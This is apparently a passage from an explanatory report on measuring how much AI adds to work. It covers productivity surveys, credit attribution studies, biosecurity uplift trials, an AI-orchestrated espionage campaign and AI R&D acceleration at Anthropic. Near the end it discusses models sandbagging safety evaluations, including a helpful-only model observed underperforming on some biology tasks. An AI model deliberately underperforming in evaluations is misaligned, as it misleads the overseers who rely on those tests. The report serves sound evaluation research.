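METR had expected task substitution to make the speed figure higher, and was surprised that the gap wasn't wider. An academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed gain of 3.9x (36 + 120 = 156 hours of work in 40), even if the website adds little value.

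METR designed its months and fraction questions about value to give consistent answers. For example, someone who would need two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have delivered half its value in one month. But the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because several people sharing one job lose time coordinating, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Depending on the question's wording, the median answer implied a gain in value of between 40% and 100%.

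METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the view that staff lowered their answers to be more realistic because they knew about its first trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower. Staff may also have lowered their answers too far, or their work may have differed from that of other respondents.

METR reviewed seven people who had put their gain at 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted it could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or output rather than value. The last two had given too little detail to judge. Because METR reviewed only very high answers, it could find overstated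 gains but not understated ones.

The sample is also far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while the response rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR paid most respondents, but people with strong views on AI may still have been more willing to finish a long survey.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how much of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Their average estimate was 27%. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

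The 27% is a rough figure because the form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered only five answers, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Someone who thought the answer was 2% had to pick the same range as someone who thought it was 19%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the ranges, the average of people's actual estimates could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

The question also covered only work that "no one would have done" without Claude. An engineer who used Claude to build a page that the design team would otherwise have built should therefore leave it out, even if the engineer could never have built it alone. This baseline is sensible for the company, but it differs from what the engineer would have produced without AI. The question also didn't specify whether to measure work in hours, tasks or importance. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, so if they measured both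 percentages the same way, about 16% of all their work would not have happened without it.

On average, staff reported that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier. The form had six boxes for getting more done but only one for getting less done, and the highest box was "more than 100%". According to Anthropic, 14% of respondents were in that group. Counting each of them as 200% instead of 100% would raise the average by 14 points.

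Respondents were asked for their names at the start of the form. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits because their answers weren't anonymous, and that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. As rough support for the survey, it cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But pull requests also include the dashboards and small tools that nobody would otherwise have built, so the rise is better evidence of more output than of more value.

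### Why the answers err

To answer these questions, people have to imagine how a month of work would have gone without AI. METR's respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, so many would have to think back more than a year or guess how they would manage today's work by hand. METR accepts that value is even harder to think about than speed. People have to imagine which tasks they would have chosen without AI, as well as how long those tasks would have taken.

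People may also mistake a saving in effort for a saving in time. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. If Claude replaces an hour of tedious typing with an hour of waiting and checking, the day may feel shorter even though it isn't. This could explain part of the gap between perceived and measured speed. To test it, researchers would need to time people's work and ask them about effort and time separately.

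People sometimes misjudge the joint result itself. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes research in which people using tools such as ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but greatly overestimated how well they had done. People who overestimate the result will probably also overstate how much the AI improved it.

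### Remembering whose idea it was

Asking people which parts of the work were theirs avoids the imagined month, but it relies on their memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember this. In the study, 184 people thought of five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it, they had to copy its text and could only delete words, so the researchers knew where everything came from.

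About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
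|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own. They seem to have partly inferred who had the idea from who wrote the sentence. More than half of participants said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length, which can help identify who wrote a sentence but can be misleading about who had the idea.

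Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. When they had put an AI's idea into their own words, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and their more confident answers were slightly less likely to be right. Participants also claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen.

Across the four rows, participants would attribute an average of about 40% of the ideas to AI, when the true figure was 50%. Their mistakes about the sentences almost exactly cancel out, so they would attribute 50% of the sentences to AI. A survey could therefore understate the AI's share of the ideas but get its average share of the text right, even if many answers about individual sentences were wrong.

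The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because few people care much about 40 short ideas they produced for a paid study, and the researchers didn't show them the original ideas again. But in real collaboration, it is often harder to tell who contributed what. An analyst may change half of an AI's suggestion and combine it with a colleague's, whereas the participants either used the chatbot's text or did without it. As Zindulka and colleagues point out, journals and courts sometimes ask people to declare their use of AI months after the work. A saved log would be more reliable than memory, and participants in the CoTrace study changed their ratings after seeing an analysis of their own logs.

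### Less credit for the same contribution

People can agree on who did what and still disagree about how much credit it deserves. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something with a partner, who was a colleague for about half of them and an AI system for the rest. The employees rated how much credit the partner deserved for various contributions. The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 meaning equal authorship.

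| Partner's contribution | AI partner | Human partner | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Elaborates on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | Yes |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Writes half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turns notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | +0.17 | No |
| Writes the whole text when asked | +1.85 | +2.47 | Yes |
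| Writes the whole text without being asked | +2.48 | +2.04 | No |

People gave the AI less credit than a colleague for most contributions, even though the descriptions were identical. They saw a colleague who wrote half the text as close to an equal author, but an AI that did the same as a secondary one. An exception was writing a complete text on its own initiative. The AI got more credit for this than for writing one on request, and not clearly less than a colleague who also took the initiative.

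Some of the participants' reasons concerned real differences in contribution. An AI usually needs someone to choose a model and write a prompt, and one participant gave the human author a little more credit for that. Other reasons had more to do with the purpose of credit, such as the effort people put in, the need for someone to take responsibility, and the fact that machines don't get paid. A low rating for the AI is therefore weak evidence that the person did most of the work. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and nearly a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs.

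The person who used the AI doesn't get all the credit that the AI is denied. In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) ran 11 experiments with 3,846 people and found that people consistently paid workers less for work done with AI. In one experiment, people imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average when nothing indicated that the designer would use AI, and $33 when the designer had asked to use it. In another, freelancers who had used AI got an imaginary bonus of $15 instead of $27, and salaried designers got $16 instead of $31. The effect also appeared with real gig workers and real money, and in experiments that held the quality of the work constant. People paid less because they thought that workers who used AI deserved less credit, although this belief affected pay less when a contract made cutting it harder to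 justify.

Workers who fear being judged for using AI have a reason to understate what it contributed. *When No One Owns the Judgment* describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but often avoided telling colleagues for fear of seeming lazy or careless. Anthropic's staff may have felt the opposite pressure, since they were telling their employer about its own product. Differences between the two groups' self-reports could therefore partly reflect what people felt safe admitting.

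### Blame for bad results

Using AI seems to reduce credit for good results without reducing blame for bad ones. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. The post is full of either useful information or harmful disinformation, and Robin wrote it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

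For the useful post, using a standard model instead of writing by hand lowered Robin's credit by 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China. For the harmful post, it made no clear difference to blame in the US or China but raised it by 11 points in the UK. Because of a programming error, the researchers had no usable data from Singapore on the post Robin wrote by hand.

Earp and colleagues also found that Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one in every condition. This is weaker evidence about AI because it was true even when Robin wrote by hand, and the researchers caution that credit and blame may not be comparable when people rate them on different scales. Changes between conditions in credit alone, or in blame alone, are more convincing. But Robin always skims the post before publishing it, so participants may have been blaming Robin for carelessness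 unrelated to AI. Someone who checked the post thoroughly and missed one subtle error might get less blame.

Participants gave Robin about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing by hand. Some explained that the model drew on Robin's own earlier work. They were crediting effort Robin made long before the post existed, which comparing the post with and without AI would not measure.

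Participants had no separate rating for the AI's share of the blame. This may matter because how much blame users get depends partly on who else people are allowed to blame. In a mock-jury experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many jurors blamed an AI system when the rules allowed it. When the rules did not, that blame often moved to the person using the AI or even to the victim. People can also use AI to escape blame. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports research in which workers were more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes.

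### Who has to answer for the work

A perfect record of contributions would not settle these disputes. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Hengzhi Ye uses peer review to explain why. Suppose two reviewers copy the same objection to a paper from a chatbot. One has studied the paper, agrees with the objection and can defend it, while the other can't explain it. The logs could be identical, but only the first reviewer has meaningfully taken responsibility for the judgement.

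Detecting AI use has the same limitation. ICML, a machine-learning conference, banned language models in one of its 2026 reviewing tracks, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. The prompts could show that a model had been involved, but not which judgements a reviewer had left to the model or could still defend.

Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgements that matter most, such as whether a paper is new or should be accepted, and require a named person to understand, endorse and answer for each. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) similarly ties authorship to a person who can defend the work, respond to challenges and correct or retract it. It argues that otherwise users of AI will keep sharing the credit while taking all the responsibility.

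Assigning responsibility in advance seems more practical than working it out from percentages afterwards. But a reviewer who can't explain an objection could ask a chatbot to write a defence of it, so institutions would sometimes need to question people directly. Assigning responsibility in advance could also make someone answerable for a judgement they had little power to change.

### Better questions

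Surveys remain useful because they are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. METR's first trial had 16 developers, all working on open-source software, whereas its survey included hundreds of people in several occupations. Companies can also survey their own employees without withholding AI from anyone.

Surveys can also explain results that measurements can't. Some Anthropic staff reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude. Some of them were cleaning up its code, but one said Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have abandoned. Timing the tasks would show both as slowdowns, although the second may be a benefit.

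People's estimates can reveal a trend even when the estimates themselves are wrong. If people always overstate their gains by the same proportion, asking the same question every year will still show whether the gains are growing. METR's respondents put their median value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. But all three figures come from one survey, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts with what they later report. Speed would be a poor measure of the trend, because people's answers could keep rising as they used AI for more tasks of little value.

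METR also recommends carefully defining what is being measured, asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers in preference to the workers themselves. Managers may be less influenced by how easy the work felt, though they also have to guess what would have happened without AI. The other surveys suggest simpler improvements, such as letting people answer anonymously, asking for a number instead of a wide range, and asking about ideas and text separately on the day of the work.

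Surveys can also ask what people would give up to keep AI. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR considers this weak evidence because a language model estimated the salaries, some respondents offered more than their estimated pay, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. In a future survey, METR would like to ask employers the same question and take AI away from some respondents for a month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

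## Safety evaluations of how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm

Safety evaluators measure "uplift", which is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. They give volunteers harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as making a weapon, then compare the results of those who have an AI model with those who don't. They use volunteers because they can't ask would-be attackers how much AI helps them. They measure uplift because restricting a model only prevents harm that people would find harder to cause without it.

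Companies have written this comparison into their safety frameworks, which set out what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

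Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. This definition includes no baseline for comparison. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it measured uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023.

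### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmless test project with a new model. The table shows invented success rates for novices with less help.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Uplift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 2% | 8 | 5.0 |
| Web search | 6% | 4 | 1.7 |
| Last year's model | 9% | 1 | 1.1 |

A company that adds safeguards whenever uplift reaches three points would add them under the first two baselines but not the third. If it compared each new model only with the previous one, and each model added one point, it would never add safeguards, even after ten models had added ten points in total. Fixing the baseline at a particular year prevents this.

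But the comparison with last year's model is also reasonable, because it measures how much harm the company could prevent by holding back the new one. If everyone can already use last year's model, that amount is one point. Every company can make the same argument about its competitors' models, though, and if they all do, nobody takes responsibility for the total.

A fixed baseline year is also hard to apply because evaluators can't give a control group the internet of 2021. They have to block AI tools on today's internet instead, which has newer tutorials and a lot of AI-written text. The control group may therefore do better than people would have in 2021, which would make the measured uplift too small.

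Anthropic also changed its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Under the April 2026 definition, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this definition already covered many models, because they make such teams more productive in general. By September, a model had to be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the work requires, so a model that doubled a specialist's speed might no longer cross the threshold. Evaluators now have to judge whether AI can replace a specialist the team would otherwise need to recruit, rather than how much it adds to the team.

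### Novices in a laboratory

Most early studies of hands-on laboratory work were small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. The research group Active Site has since run a much larger trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks between June and August 2025. The tasks used materials chosen to be safe and together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and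 OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

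The other results are more favourable to AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, but the difference approached statistical significance on only one, growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

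Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices answered biology questions and did other computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science and programming experience, worked either only with AI or only without it, and usually did a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

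Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and their overall accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5%. On a virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

The paper reports an odds ratio of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, which its headline describes as AI making novices 4.16 times as accurate. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to 18% accuracy. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its original level, rather than 4.16 times.

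The researchers also tested the models alone, as in a three-arm experiment, and the models often outperformed the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. This is worrying for safety evaluators because the novices could have scored higher by copying the models' answers, so the measured uplift was smaller than the models could have provided.

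On one set of questions, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 28%, and the best model alone scored 21%. The difference could be a benefit of working together, but some participants had found the questions published online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

The one set of tasks where AI didn't help, a long virology exercise, shows how much a baseline can matter. The researchers gave everyone the published paper on which the exercise was based. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI might have helped if participants had needed to search for the paper themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

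### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the gap between 1.42 and 4.16 comes from comparing different measures. In the laboratory trial, the success rate for growing cells was 1.25 times as high with AI, but the odds ratio was about 1.8. Converting the computer study's figure to accuracy lowers it to about 3.5, which is still far above 1.42.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the remaining gap. A novice who gets the right answer from a model can type it in, but someone growing cells also needs steady hands and has to judge whether the cells look healthy. A video may teach this better than text, which would explain why both groups valued YouTube. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the laboratory tasks, and novices had little chance of noticing.

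The control groups differed too. In the laboratory trial, people without AI had eight weeks of four-hour sessions, enough time to find a lot of information by searching. More than half of them succeeded at growing cells, so AI could not have doubled the success rate on that task. In the computer study, people without AI had much less time and got nearly everything wrong, which left more room for improvement.

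So the results are compatible. AI available in mid-2025 greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions, and probably improved their laboratory work a little. The laboratory trial is good evidence against a very large effect on a typical task, at least for those models and users, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They assumed that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated they needed about 75 people in each group. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

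For a trial comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430.

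That means about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. Active Site used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and would need about 340 people in each group.

METR (2026), a note by one of the trial's authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million, but the real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

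No practical trial is large enough to measure how AI affects very rare successes. If AI raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, detecting the increase would take about 235,000 people in each group. An increase that small could still matter a great deal if enough people tried.

Researchers can get more information from fewer people by measuring partial progress. Hong and colleagues recorded how far each participant got, and for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. But getting further is less relevant to safety than finishing, since someone who gets stuck at the last step hasn't made anything.

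### Uplift trials in system cards

AI companies publish their own evaluations in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, which had used groups of 8 to 10 people.

Anthropic's trials were still small in April 2026. In one, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. The ten who used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

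Participants with Mythos Preview therefore averaged 2.3 fewer failures than those with Opus 4.6. But in an earlier trial, ten biologists with the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, only 1.3 more than the Mythos Preview group. It would be odd for Opus 4.5 to be more helpful than Opus 4.6. The difference between their groups may be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 group being able to spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three.

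The trial also tested Mythos Preview alone. Over five runs, it averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. There is no sign that the biologists improved the results, but five runs are too few to rule out a modest contribution.

Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, whatever the control group did, so its verdict didn't depend on any of these differences. This makes sense for a task where a single failure ruins the protocol, because reducing the number from eight to four would count as a large uplift even though the protocol still wouldn't work.

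For Claude Mythos 5.1, the September system card reports ratings by experts but no comparison with a control group. After developing scenarios with the model, experts rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts had to imagine working without the model, as people do in productivity surveys. One expert who tested Mythos Preview also pointed out that a model may seem most helpful on unfamiliar subjects partly because users can't spot its mistakes there.

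Another exercise tested how far AI can replace expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. This suggests that AI made specialist knowledge less important for the task, but the exercise can't show how much less because no team worked without AI. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they were again imagining how they would have done without it.

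When the evidence is uncertain, a company's verdict also depends on what it does by default. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that o3 did not reach its High threshold for biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science training. Novices in the laboratory trial and the computer study could use both models. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is poor evidence that AI helps, but it is also not enough for a company that needs to rule out a doubling.

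### An espionage campaign that was 80–90% AI

After an attack, it is easier to find out how much of the work AI did than how much it added to the attackers' ability. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into some of them. AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations.

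This doesn't show that the attackers needed AI. A state-sponsored group probably has skilled hackers, who might have carried out the same attacks with more staff or more time.

Even the saving in labour is uncertain, because hackers already automate much of their work with ordinary software. If people would otherwise have done everything by hand, cutting their part to 10–20% would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. But if ordinary software would have handled 70% of the steps, cutting people's part from 30% to 15% would only double the number of operations. Like any production share, the percentage also depends on what investigators count. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that critics were sceptical of the figure.

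To estimate uplift, investigators would need to know what the group could do before it had AI, such as how many organisations it attacked in a typical month and how often it succeeded. If novices had carried out the campaign with AI doing the same 80–90% of the work, they could have gained an entirely new capability.

### Why a trial can understate the risk

Participants may use AI badly. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose problems. People who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough. Attackers with months to practise might do better than both light and heavy users. Evaluators can allow for this by testing the model alone or by pairing participants with skilled users, as in the crop exercise.

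The model may also refuse to help. Active Site therefore used models without safety classifiers, and Anthropic runs many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version with its safeguards removed. Such tests measure how much a model helps someone who gets past the safeguards. That may be close to how much the public version helps everyone else, since in the computer study 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having had difficulty with safeguards.

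METR notes that four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, and current models are much stronger than the ones it tested. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. METR suggests running large trials about every six months to check the faster tests that companies use for each release. This would work only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after the trial, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

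A model might also do worse work on purpose without disclosing it. OpenAI calls intentional underperformance "sandbagging" and has made it a category for safety research. Sandbagging could make an uplift trial greatly underestimate how much a model can help. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI, and 16% would succeed with a model working at full ability. If the model sandbagged and only 10% succeeded, the measured uplift would be 5 percentage points instead of 11. Detecting that uplift would take about 430 people in each group instead of about 120, so a small trial would probably miss it.

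Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect in such a trial because it can look like an honest mistake. Anthropic saw the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refuse or underperform on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though it believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Evaluators could check for deliberate underperformance by giving a model tasks that differ only in how dangerous they sound.

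Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because users don't realise they need to look elsewhere. A company that tried this would have to make sure that the version it gave evaluators didn't give such answers.

### Why a trial can overstate the risk

Most evaluations measure something easier than causing harm. Answering a virology question correctly doesn't show that a person could make an experiment work, and Anthropic says there would be a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out. Active Site's trial came closer to real work, but it provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the process into separate tasks, so participants never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. If AI helps less with those parts, its effect on the whole project will be smaller than its effect on the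 tasks.

Rubrics can make this worse by giving points for partial success. In another Anthropic trial in April 2026, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic scenarios. Graders judged none of the plans to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. An average score could have risen substantially without changing that result.

The control group may also have less help than real novices would. Active Site blocked email and messaging and didn't let participants post questions on forums, so nobody could ask a knowledgeable friend. These restrictions applied to both groups, but people with AI had a partial substitute for such a friend. If the control group could have asked for help, the uplift might have been smaller.

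Uplift on a task also differs from an increase in danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

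## How much of faster AI research is due to AI

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI's effect on AI research, because models that help build their successors could leave people less time to find problems with each one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

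In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it was not reporting a measured doubling.

"Plausibly attributable" is a low standard. Anthropic can meet it without working out whether AI caused 40% or 80% of the increase, but forecasters and regulators may need to know the share.

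### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to answer that question from inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

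METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

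Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what had been removed. Readers can therefore check parts of the argument but have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

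### How much faster

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace.

The public part of the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores of Anthropic's models from before October 2025 and another to the scores of its models since then. In METR's main analysis, the second line is 1.9 times as steep as the first, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

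That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumptions behind the index, which has to place tasks on a scale of difficulty that has no natural unit. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

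The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, other developers can't serve as a control group, because they use AI in their research too.

A one-time jump in scores can also look like a change of pace. If Anthropic released one unusually large model, its scores would rise suddenly and might then continue at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at public models could explain Claude Mythos this way, but that the unreleased models rule it out. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. There may still have been both a jump and a change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on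 the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

The customer-support study used agents who did not yet have the assistant as its baseline. METR has no AI-free version of Anthropic to compare against, so it uses the company's own past. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, the ratio is too high as a measure of what changed. If AI was already helping by 2025, when Claude Code came out, the ratio leaves out some of AI's contribution.

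### From a faster pace to AI's share

The estimate of 1.9 doesn't measure what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 most of the acceleration was due to AI, "perhaps" about 80%.

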